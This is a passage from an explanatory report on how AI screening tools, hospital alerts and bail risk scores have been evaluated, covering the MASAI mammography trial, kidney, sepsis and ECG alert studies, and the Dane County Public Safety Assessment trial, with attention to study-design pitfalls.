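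Interval cancers are a sensible surrogate for deaths, since they tend to be aggressive. But fewer interval cancers would only be a reason to expect fewer deaths, and MASAI did not establish a fall in interval cancers. Some of the women whose cancers AI found earlier might also have survived with later treatment.

The trial covered a single round of screening. The gain in detection could shrink in later rounds if the extra cancers found with AI were mostly ones that earlier readings had missed. The researchers are still working out whether the time radiologists save justifies the cost of the software. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and all four sites used the same make of mammography machine, so results could differ elsewhere.

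### Evidence from other screening programmes

The European expert panel cites two non-randomized studies in which detection also rose with AI, by 17% and 18%. They are weaker evidence than MASAI that AI caused the increase, but it would be surprising if the Swedish result were a fluke.

Studies of old mammograms suggest that AI could also reduce interval cancers. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* describes an analysis of 115,973 British scans in which AI detected 25% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings. Such studies probably exaggerate how many interval cancers AI would prevent, because no radiologist had to decide whether to believe it. In MASAI, radiologists dismissed most of the AI's warnings, which they had to do to avoid recalling thousands of healthy women.

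The British researchers also found that local databases lacked some interval cancers. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, they added known cases until each screening service's interval cancer rate in the sample matched its rate in national records. Without that correction, both the radiologists and the AI would have seemed to miss fewer cancers than they did.

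A newer model will not necessarily catch more of the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared MASAI's version of Transpara with a later one on Norwegian mammograms. The later version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It gave the top score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the old version. The update would have looked clearly better in a test that used only cancers found at screening.

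AI may still help when a mammogram shows nothing, by choosing who should have a different test. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI identified women who had normal mammograms but a high risk of cancer. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that those who then had an MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" less than a fifth as high as the others. The benefit came from combining AI selection with MRI, so it does not show that radiologists read mammograms better with AI.

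*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, calls for a randomized trial in a second health system. England has now begun recruiting for one, named EDITH, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). British women usually wait three years between screenings, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear, so a difference in their number should be easier to detect.

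## Hospital alerts for kidney injury, sepsis and heart disease

A radiologist opens a mammogram to look for cancer, so an AI score about cancer fits the task. A hospital alert usually interrupts a doctor or nurse who has opened a patient's record for some other reason. It may warn of a danger they have missed, or one they already know about or can't treat. Evaluations of these alerts have produced very different results, partly because the alerts differ and because some study designs can't separate an alert's effect from other changes.

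### A kidney alert with no overall benefit

Acute kidney injury is a sudden drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It causes no symptoms, so doctors detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up alert on 6,030 adult inpatients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. When a clinician opened an eligible patient's record, the software randomly assigned the patient to the alert or to usual care. For patients in the alert group, everyone who could write orders then saw the alert, typically seven clinicians per patient. The alert let them add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list and linked to a menu of low-risk tests, but it did not recommend any treatment.

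The alert changed what clinicians did, though not by much. They recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% under usual care, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8%. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% under usual care. The relative risk was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.13. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 20% reduction in relative risk, and the interval extends only to a 7% reduction. This is much firmer evidence against a useful benefit than the Kenyan trial could provide.

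### Harm or chance at two hospitals?

Four of the hospitals were teaching hospitals and two were not. Deaths within 14 days followed a different pattern in each group:

| | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk of death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four teaching hospitals** | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| **Two non-teaching hospitals** | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
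| **All six** | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) | – |

If the alert had no effect at the two non-teaching hospitals, a gap this large would arise by chance in about three trials out of 1,000. Wilson and colleagues had planned to examine each hospital separately, and they added a formal test for differences between hospitals before the alert started at these two, where deaths later rose. They also checked records from the two years before the trial, when 8.6% of kidney-injury patients at these hospitals died within 14 days. That matches the rate under usual care in the trial, so an unusually low death rate in the usual-care group does not explain the gap.

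But the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. There are 15 ways to choose two hospitals out of six, and the worst pair will often look alarming even if an alert is harmless. Testing whether the effect varied across all six hospitals avoids this problem. The result was borderline, since variation that large would occur in about one trial in 20 if the alert had the same effect everywhere. Adjusting for how ill the patients were at the start lowered the relative risk at the two hospitals from 1.82 to 1.58, which suggests that the alert group there happened to include sicker patients.

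At the usual-care death rate, the alert group would have had about 27 fewer deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals and about 27 more at the four teaching hospitals. Anyone who concludes from these figures that the alert killed patients at the non-teaching hospitals should at least consider that it saved about as many at the teaching hospitals, which few people would believe.

The researchers looked for a cause of the deaths but did not find one. Extra fluids could have overloaded patients' hearts and lungs, but accounting for fluids did not explain the deaths, and neither did accounting for drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert, or the number of other alerts. The alert might have distracted staff from more urgent work or led them to act when waiting would have been better, but the trial did not measure either.

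Previous research doesn't settle the matter. In the team's earlier trial at a different hospital, 7.7% of patients died with an alert and 7.1% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024), a 2015 trial by Wilson and colleagues found more dialysis among surgical patients whose doctors received alerts. That is a different harm in a different subgroup, so it is less convincing than a second finding of the same harm would be.

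Harm is therefore a serious possibility but has not been established. Wilson and colleagues mostly treat it this way, but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which goes too far for a comparison based on 92 deaths. Even a modest chance of harm is a good reason for a hospital to switch off an alert with no demonstrated benefit. The trial's independent safety board had no way to notice the problem, because it reviewed the combined results but not those of individual hospitals, and deaths were equally common in the two groups overall.

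### How a change over time can look like a benefit

Kidney alerts had seemed more promising in non-randomized studies, which provide weaker evidence than randomized trials. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* covers ten non-randomized studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes, and three randomized trials with less favourable results. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths, although kidney injury worsened less often with alerts.

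Many non-randomized studies compare patients before and after a hospital installs an alert. Suppose 10% of patients with some illness die in the year before and 9% in the year after. The alert may have saved one patient in 100, but the hospital may have hired more nurses, a bad flu season may have ended, or deaths may have been falling for years. A comparison group helps separate these explanations. If deaths fell from 10% to 9.2% over the same period at a similar hospital without the alert, the alert accounts for at most 0.2 points of the 1-point drop. This subtraction, called difference-in-differences, assumes that death rates at the two hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the alert.

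*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes a study by Verma and colleagues in which deaths fell after a machine-learning tool was introduced. When the researchers added a comparison group, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out the possibility that the tool had no effect.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examined COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat with antibiotics and fluids. Two emergency departments in San Diego began using it in December 2022. When the model estimated a high risk, the patient's nurse saw an alert with the main reasons for it and could message the doctor. The study included 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch and 1,152 from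 the 145 days after, but had no separate comparison group.

The researchers tried to account for other changes by forecasting what would have happened without the alert. They fitted a statistical model to monthly death rates before the launch, allowing for the season, the number of patients, COVID-19 infections, and patients' age and illness. They then projected that model forward and compared its forecast with the actual deaths:

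| | Patients with sepsis who died in hospital |
|---|---|
| Before the launch | 10.3% |
| Forecast for afterwards without the alert | 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%) |
| Actual rate afterwards | 9.5% |

The estimated benefit is 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives over five months. More than half of it comes from a forecast rise in deaths that did not happen. The death rate itself fell by 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%, and a standard calculation gives an interval from a fall of nearly 3 points to a rise of about 1. Forecasting a rise is reasonable because the alert ran mostly in winter, when more sepsis patients die. But the researchers had data from only two earlier winters, both disrupted by COVID-19, so the forecast depends heavily on how well the model accounted for the pandemic.

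An alert can also change who counts as a patient with sepsis. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, both of which depend on clinicians' decisions. If the alert led doctors to test and treat milder cases, those patients would enter the "after" group and lower its death rate even if the alert saved no one. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the launch and 7.9 afterwards. Winter infections could explain the increase, and the two groups looked equally ill on the study's measures, so the alert may not have added milder cases. But about 100 extra mild cases would be enough to account for the whole 0.8-point fall in the death rate.

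Staff also received training and regular feedback, so the study can't separate the effect of the alert from theirs. Boussina and colleagues say the hospitals had no other improvement programme at the time, but deaths fell clearly at only one of the two. Some benefit is plausible, because the share of patients who received the full recommended sepsis treatment rose from 48.3% to 53.4%. The researchers call for randomized trials. The randomized trials cited in their article and in the 2026 review have conflicting results. One trial of 142 patients reported fewer deaths, while another, by Scott and colleagues, found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. Studies of courts before and after they adopted risk scores have the same difficulty with trends.

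### Comparing users with non-users

Adams and colleagues (2022) compared sepsis patients according to how staff responded to alerts from TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University. According to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, deaths were 18.7% lower among sepsis patients when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when confirmation took longer.

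Prompt confirmation could save lives by speeding up treatment, but the same pattern could arise if it did nothing. Suppose the system correctly flags 1,000 patients with sepsis. In 600 of them the infection is obvious, and 10% will die. The other 400 have several illnesses, which makes sepsis harder to recognize, and 20% will die. Clinicians promptly confirm the alert for 500 of the obvious cases and 100 of the complicated ones.

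| | Obvious cases | Complicated cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed promptly** | 50 deaths in 500 (10%) | 20 in 100 (20%) | 70 in 600 (11.7%) |
| **Not confirmed promptly** | 10 deaths in 100 (10%) | 60 in 300 (20%) | 70 in 400 (17.5%) |

Deaths are a third lower with prompt confirmation, even though it prevented no deaths. The bias can also make a prompt response seem harmful, if staff rush to the patients who look closest to death.

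The remedy is to compare similar patients, as the separate columns of the table do. Roy Adams told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible. This removes differences that appear in the records, but not those that a doctor notices at the bedside and nobody records. Freethink also points out that staff may respond late to an alert because they are overwhelmed, and their patients may do worse with or without an alert. For these reasons, the researchers describe their result as an association. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, calls the study a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality", which is too strong because prompt confirmation of alerts was not randomly assigned.

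Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so even with perfect adjustment the study can't show how many of the quick responses would have happened without one. It might still show that a quick response to sepsis saves lives.

The San Diego study used a similar comparison to explain how COMPOSER might work. Patients got antibiotics almost seven hours sooner when the nurse chose to notify the doctor immediately than when the nurse suspected no infection. But nurses would naturally call the doctor about the patients who most clearly needed antibiotics.

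A trial of screening for an irregular heartbeat in England allows both comparisons. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025) reports that Hill and colleagues used machine learning to choose people for heart tests. In the intention-to-treat comparison, 5.63% of all high-risk people offered testing received a diagnosis, compared with 4.93% under usual care, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among those who took the tests, the figure was 9.41%. Testing does find more cases, but people who turn up for a test may also be more likely to have something wrong with them.

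### Two alerts from heart tracings

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity through sensors on the skin. AI can find patterns in these tracings that doctors don't normally look for. Two randomized trials of alerts based on these patterns had different results.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) tested alerts for hospital patients whose hearts might be pumping weakly. An ultrasound scan can check for this, but patients in the alert group were about as likely to have one (17.1%) as the others (17.3%). Death rates were also similar, at 4.3% and 4.5%. Because the alerts didn't lead to more scans, they had little chance of helping through earlier diagnosis.

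*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert about the risk of death from any cause. The trial assigned 15,965 patients of 39 physicians at two Taiwanese hospitals to the alert or to usual care. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the usual-care group had died. The hazard ratio, which compares the groups' rates of death over the follow-up period, was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

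Nearly all of the benefit was among patients with high-risk tracings, where the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). This subgroup result is much more credible than the one in the kidney trial, because the researchers planned the analysis in advance and an alert ought to help mainly the patients it flags. It is also consistent with the overall result. About 10% of patients had a high-risk tracing, and Topol, in *when medical ai is lifesaving*, puts the benefit at seven lives per 100 of them. That implies about 56 fewer deaths, as does the difference between 4.3% and 3.6% across the whole alert group.

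It is less clear how the alert saved them. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. That drop accounts for only about two of the seven lives per 100 and is based on roughly 20 deaths. If the overall result is right, the alert worked mostly as a general warning that a patient was in danger.

The evidence is good, but the trial needs repeating. The confidence interval barely excludes no effect, and the physicians knew which patients had alerts. The same physicians treated both groups, so spillover like that suspected in Kenya may have made the benefit look smaller. But if intensive-care beds were scarce, flagged patients may have taken beds that control patients would otherwise have had. Some of the apparent benefit would then reflect deaths shifted to the control group rather than prevented. The researchers' institution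 has licensed the algorithm to a computer manufacturer, and many of the researchers could profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

### Why might some alerts help?

These studies fit fairly well with the hypothesis that an alert helps when it gives clinicians information they lacked and they can respond with a treatment that works.

| Alert | New information? | Possible response | Deaths |
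|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury (Wilson and colleagues) | Often not | More tests, but no proven treatment | No overall change |
| Sepsis (Boussina and colleagues) | Sometimes | Earlier antibiotics and fluids | Possible fall, without randomization |
| Weak heart (2025 trial) | Probably | An ultrasound scan, which doctors did not order more often | No detected change |
| High risk of death (Lin and colleagues) | Probably | Closer attention and intensive care | Fall |

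Clinicians recorded kidney injury for 63% of patients without any alert, so many of the alerts gave them information they already had. The same problem can be harder to spot in a predictive model. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent predictive ability came from signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

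False alarms are another possible explanation. They contribute to alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore even important warnings because there are so many. According to the same commentary, staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. But the kidney alert was almost never wrong, since laboratory errors triggered it for only 11 of the 6,030 patients. Earlier research suggested that only one in five COMPOSER alerts would be correct at the chosen threshold, yet nurses left just 6% of them without a response. Each nurse received fewer than two a month, which probably made the errors easier to tolerate.

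Some conditions justify more false alarms than others. In a South Korean emergency department, *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (2026) found that AI detected 96.7% of cases of a serious type of heart attack, compared with 68.3% for physicians alone. But it correctly ruled out the condition in only 75.9% of the other patients, compared with 84.5% for physicians. Many hospitals would accept those extra false alarms for a treatable emergency, but not for a condition that doctors can do little to treat.

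Four studies are too few to establish what makes alerts work, especially when they differ in disease, hospital and design. A better test would change one feature of an alert and keep the rest the same. Wilson's team came close to this with an alert that appeared when a patient with kidney injury was taking a drug that could worsen the injury, which gave the doctor something specific to stop. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that doctors stopped the drugs more often in that randomized trial of more than 5,000 patients, published as *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (2023). Patients did better in one subgroup, but that finding calls for the same caution as the deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals.

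## Dane County: a randomized trial of risk scores for bail

In hospital trials, researchers can count deaths among all the patients, whatever the doctors decided. Bail is harder to study because when a judge requires cash bail, no one can observe what the person would have done without it. The first randomized trial of a modern risk score for bail took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. The score changed some decisions, but the researchers detected no change in crime, missed court dates or time in jail. The data also led to a method for comparing errors that can't be counted directly.

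### The score and the hearing

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors about a person's criminal history, current charge and age. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime. A second formula combines these with local policy to recommend release or cash bail. Neither formula uses race or gender. Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey use the PSA statewide, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024).

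*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes hearings in which a court commissioner dealt with 20 to 40 people a day and spent three to seven minutes on each. The main choice was between a signature bond, which lets a person go on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. The researchers treat a signature bond as release and cash bail as intervention. This is a simplification, since some people pay their bail and go home, while others with signature bonds stay in jail for another reason, such as an immigration hold.

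The commissioner and the lawyers received a printout of the score if the case number was even, and the software blocked printing if it was odd. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose a case's group. Assignment continued for 30 months, and the researchers followed each case for up to two years.

Randomization was especially useful because the county was making many other changes. It had recently cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, and during the trial it relaxed drug testing and extended text reminders of court dates. These reforms would have distorted a before-and-after comparison, but they affected both groups in the trial.

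One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the great majority of the cases. He called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. When the researchers asked him in December 2019, he said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail.

### The final results

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. They give the example of people who scored 5 for new crime, the second-highest score:

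| Decision for people with a score of 5 | Commissioner saw the score | Commissioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

Across all cases, 28% of people in the group with the score were arrested or cited for a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. This difference was not significant, and neither were the differences in missed court dates, days in jail, measures of racial fairness, and arrests or citations for violent crime.

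Danser and colleagues conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect", but the data are a little less definite. With roughly 4,700 cases in the trial, a standard calculation gives an interval for the difference in new crime from about 1.5 percentage points lower with the score to 3.5 points higher. A large reduction is very unlikely, but a one-point reduction is possible.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would provide the score for every eligible defendant from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report.

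### Why crime did not fall

Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations but are not certain of either. One is that the score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores for the risk of missing court did so only slightly more often than those with low scores. The scores for new crime and violent crime showed a similar pattern.

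This evidence also has a selective labels problem. If the commissioner set high bail for the most worrying high scorers and they stayed in jail, the comparison leaves them out, and the remaining high scorers will be safer than high scorers in general. Those released may also have had closer supervision and more reminders. The score could therefore separate risks better than these figures suggest. To check, researchers would need to estimate what the detained people would have done if released, which they can sometimes do by comparing strict and lenient judges.

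The other explanation is that bail hardly affected behaviour. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave after a signature bond but not after, for example, a low cash bail. If so, even large changes in bail decisions would barely affect crime. Among people with a score of 5, the PSA moved 13 in every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail. If cash bail deterred 5% of those 13, it would prevent 0.65 crimes per 100 people. Detecting a drop that small from a rate of 28% would take more than 70,000 people with that score in each group, by the formula used for the Kenyan trial.

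A better score might help if the current one is poor. But if bail deters only one person in 20, even a perfect score could prevent at most five crimes per 100 people, and the county might gain more from changing what happens after release.

### Comparing errors that nobody can count

Similar crime rates don't show whether decisions improved. A commissioner could reduce crime by requiring high cash bail from everyone, but that would seriously harm people who posed no danger. A score that left crime unchanged but spared many people unnecessary bail would be a success. An evaluation therefore has to count both decisions that were too lenient and decisions that were too harsh.

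False negatives, the people who reoffend after a signature bond, are easy to count. Nobody can identify the false positives, since someone given cash bail may have avoided reoffending only because they were in jail or had money at stake.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that randomization makes it possible to work out the difference in false positives between the two groups, even though the number in each group remains unknown. Take a hypothetical trial with 1,000 cases in each group:

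| | Without the score | With the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, and reoffended (false negatives) | 180 | 170 | −10 |
| Released, and did not reoffend (true negatives) | 540 | 560 | +20 |
| Cash bail | 280 | 270 | −10 |
| Cash bail for harmless people (false positives) | unknown | unknown | **−20** |

A harmless person here is someone who would not reoffend if released without cash bail. Because assignment was random, both groups should contain the same number of harmless people, apart from sampling error. Each harmless person is either released without cash bail or given cash bail, so if the commissioner released 20 more of them in the group with the score, 20 fewer in that group must have received cash bail.

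As long as both groups have the same number of harmless people, that number doesn't affect the difference in false positives. If each group has 800, there are 260 false positives without the score and 240 with it. If each has 600, there are 60 and 40, again a difference of 20. With the score, false negatives fall by 1 percentage point, false positives by 2, and total errors by 3.

In symbols, let *TN* and *FP* be the shares of true negatives and false positives, with 1 marking the group with the score and 0 the group without it. Then

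*TN*₁ + *FP*₁ = *TN*₀ + *FP*₀,

and therefore

*FP*₁ − *FP*₀ = *TN*₀ − *TN*₁.

If *FN* is the share of false negatives and *c* is again the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative, the change in average loss is

(*FN*₁ − *FN*₀) + *c* × (*TN*₀ − *TN*₁).

Everything in this expression except *c* comes from people the commissioner released, whose baseline outcomes the researchers could observe.

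An equation just before Theorem 1 in the published article appears to have the wrong sign. It sets the change in false positives equal to the change in true negatives, rather than to its negative. In the example, that would turn 20 fewer false positives into 20 more, and 30 fewer errors into 10 more. Theorem 1 itself is correct, as is the corresponding equation in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

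### Did the commissioner make fewer errors with the score?

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first arrests from the trial's early data, about 40% of the cases it eventually enrolled. The commissioner went against the score's recommendation in 30% of cases without the printout and 24.5% with it. With the printout, the share of people he released fell from 57% to 48% where the score recommended cash bail and rose from 85% to 89% where it recommended release. These changes almost cancelled out, and he released 705 people with the printout and 705 without it.

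Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, published the counts from a slightly earlier version of the data, which are enough to try the method by hand:

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, and reoffended | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Released, and did not reoffend | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |

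False negatives fell by 1.1 points and false positives by 0.7, so total errors fell by about 1.7 points. But the 95% interval runs from about 9 points fewer errors to 5.5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjusted for people's recorded characteristics, also found no significant change in either kind of error. The same was true for missed court dates and violent crime, and for men, women, white people and non-white people separately.

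They call their estimates "relatively precise", which seems too strong if their intervals are anywhere near as wide as this one. A better reason to doubt that the score helped much is that it changed only about 5.6% of decisions, assuming it never moved any away from its recommendations. It could not have corrected more errors than that, and some of the changes were probably for the worse.

Missed court dates are arguably the fairest measure of commissioners' cash bail decisions. Wisconsin law allowed them to set cash bail only as high as necessary to make a person return to court, and in practice they thought mainly about the next court date. Preventing new crime was not a legal purpose of cash bail.

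### Would the score do better without the commissioner?

No group in the trial had its bail decided by the score alone, but the researchers could calculate the score's recommendation for every case and compare it with the commissioner's decision. Only the cases where the two disagreed matter for this comparison, because where they agreed, they were right or wrong together.

In every 1,000 cases without the printout, the commissioner released about 207 people for whom the score recommended cash bail. Their baseline outcomes are known. He also required cash bail from about 94 people whom the score would have released, and their baseline outcomes are unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that 75 of the 207 reoffended and 132 did not. Following the score would have eliminated 75 false negatives and added 132 false positives. The 94 could shift the balance either way:

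| Change if the score decided alone, per 1,000 cases | If all 94 were harmless | If all 94 would have reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | −75 | +19 |
| False positives | +38 | +132 |
| All errors | −37 | +151 |

The two columns are bounds, and the true values lie between them. The score would produce more false positives whatever the 94 would have done if released, but it might make more or fewer errors in total. Randomization narrows the bounds. When the commissioner saw the score, he overrode a recommendation to release in about 74 cases per 1,000 instead of 94, so fewer baseline outcomes are missing.

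The real results follow a similar pattern. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would produce substantially more false positives than the commissioner alone, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. For non-white people, the score alone would also produce significantly more total errors.

Whether the commissioner is preferable therefore depends on the cost of an unnecessary bail order. In the illustration, the score's best case eliminates 75 false negatives at the price of 38 extra false positives. The commissioner is certain to be better only if 38 × *c* exceeds 75, which means that *c* must be above about 2. Ben-Michael and colleagues did the equivalent calculation with the real data, allowing for chance:

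| Outcome used to judge the decision | The data favour the commissioner alone if *c* is at least |
|---|---|
| New crime | 1.78 |
| Missed court date | 1.63 |
| New violent crime | 0.35 |

Below these values, the data don't show whether the commissioner or the score alone is better. They don't show the score alone to be better at any value of *c* from 0.01 to 100. Someone who thinks an unnecessary bail order is twice as bad as a missed crime should therefore prefer the commissioner, but the overall figures for new crime don't settle the choice for someone who thinks the two are equally bad. The article's abstract says that replacing the judge with the score "yields worse classification performance", without mentioning that this result depends on how the two errors are weighted.

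The weights are more demanding than they may look. Suppose a person has a probability *p* of reoffending after release. Releasing them has an expected loss of *p*, and requiring cash bail has an expected loss of *c* × (1 − *p*). Cash bail is better only if

*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*).

The risk has to be above 50% with equal weights, and above 64% with *c* = 1.78. Few defendants are likely to be that risky, so a lenient decision-maker has an advantage. This also explains the low figure for violent crime. The score recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, but only about 5% were later arrested for a violent crime, so most of those recommendations must count as false positives on that measure.

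The commissioner may have made fewer false positives simply because he required cash bail less often, so the comparison doesn't show that he was good at spotting dangerous people. With false positives and false negatives weighted equally, his decisions produced fewer errors than releasing everyone would have only if more than half of the people he gave cash bail would have reoffended without it, and the trial can't measure that share.

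The same method can test an AI system that was not part of the trial, if researchers can get its recommendation for each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was also harsher than the commissioner and produced many more false positives. This result is weak evidence about current models, which have long since surpassed Llama 3. Llama 3 also lacked information that the commissioner had, such as the police account of the arrest and anything the lawyers said at the hearing.

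The score might still help in selected cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for a simple rule about when to show it to commissioners, and the best one showed it only for people with fairly high scores and the warning flag for violence. That rule reduced total errors by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

### Did the score work only through the bail decision?

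The method assumes that the score affects defendants only by changing the bail decision. Otherwise, the same person might behave differently after release depending on their group, and the two groups would no longer contain equal numbers of harmless people.

The hearings gave some reason to doubt this assumption, which Ben-Michael and colleagues say the trial's design guarantees. According to Greiner and colleagues, the commissioner usually mentioned the score when announcing his decision, and a court employee often brought it up if he forgot. In a hearing described by PBS Wisconsin, a commissioner called the case of a man accused of attacking his fiancée "a close call", then decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment" and release him. A defendant might take such a remark as encouragement or as a warning, but these remarks seem unlikely to have affected many people's behaviour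 for months.

Supervision is a more serious concern. When a commissioner referred someone for supervision without specifying how strict it should be, staff followed the PSA system's recommendation in the group with the score and their own judgement in the other group. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that release conditions could violate the assumption.

A small effect of this kind could mislead. Suppose the score changes no bail decisions, but better supervision stops 10 released people per 1,000 from reoffending. False negatives fall by 10 and true negatives rise by 10. An analyst using the method would infer that false positives had also fallen by 10, and would report 20 fewer errors even though every bail decision was the same. Worse supervision would have the opposite effect and could hide a real improvement.

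The method also assumes that showing the score in one case does not affect decisions in another. Hanson told the researchers that he had become better at guessing the score when he did not have it. If he applied what he had learned to the odd-numbered cases, the two groups would become more alike and the trial would underestimate the score's effect, as may have happened with the clinicians in Kenya. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each defendant's first arrest during the study, so Hanson could not have relied on remembering a score from an earlier hearing, but he could still have learned how the formula works.

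### When the right prediction prevents nothing

Judging decisions by the baseline outcome alone has a further limit, which is especially important if bail rarely deters anyone. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into three types according to what they would do under each decision:

| Type | After release without cash bail | After the stricter decision | Decision that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
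| Safe | No new crime | No new crime | Release |
| Preventable | New crime | No new crime | Cash bail |
| Risky | New crime | New crime | Cash bail |

Cash bail does not prevent anything for risky people, but it may still burden them and their families, so one could argue for releasing them or trying something else.

Suppose that 300 in every 1,000 people would reoffend after release without cash bail, and that requiring it would stop only 50 of them. In the earlier example, the score led to 10 fewer false negatives per 1,000 cases. If those 10 people were typical of the 300, requiring cash bail from them would stop fewer than two from reoffending. The commissioner would be better at identifying people who reoffend, with almost no benefit to public safety. Sparing the 20 harmless people cash bail would be a much clearer gain.

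It would be better to score each decision by what the defendant would do under every possible decision, but only one of those outcomes can be observed. Imai and colleagues estimate how many defendants have each combination of outcomes. Their method assumes, among other things, that defendants with the same recorded characteristics are equally risky even if they receive different decisions. That is doubtful when the commissioner also hears about their jobs and families, so the researchers test how much the results change if the assumption is wrong. They also assume that stricter decisions never cause crime, although they note that needing to find money for bail could lead some people to commit it.

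## Kentucky and Virginia: what changed when courts adopted risk scores

In Dane County, cases were randomly assigned to come with a risk score or not. Most courts that adopt a score start using it for everyone at once, as Kentucky did for bail and Virginia for sentencing. Researchers in those states therefore had to compare decisions before and after the change, or between people with scores just above and just below a cut-off. They found that judges in both states responded to the scores but often went against them. In Virginia, the researchers detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

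### Kentucky's law and its fading effect

Kentucky has had some kind of bail score since the 1970s, but judges didn't have to use it. A 2011 law made the score a mandatory part of bail decisions. It also made release without a cash deposit the default for anyone at low or moderate risk, although judges could still decide otherwise. Legislators hoped to reverse a decade of growth in the state's jails and prisons.

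Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk people rose from 63% to 67%. It would have reached 100% if judges had always followed the default. Within a couple of years, the rate was lower than before the law. The median judge released 37% of these people without requiring money, while some judges released more than 70% this way and a few released almost nobody.

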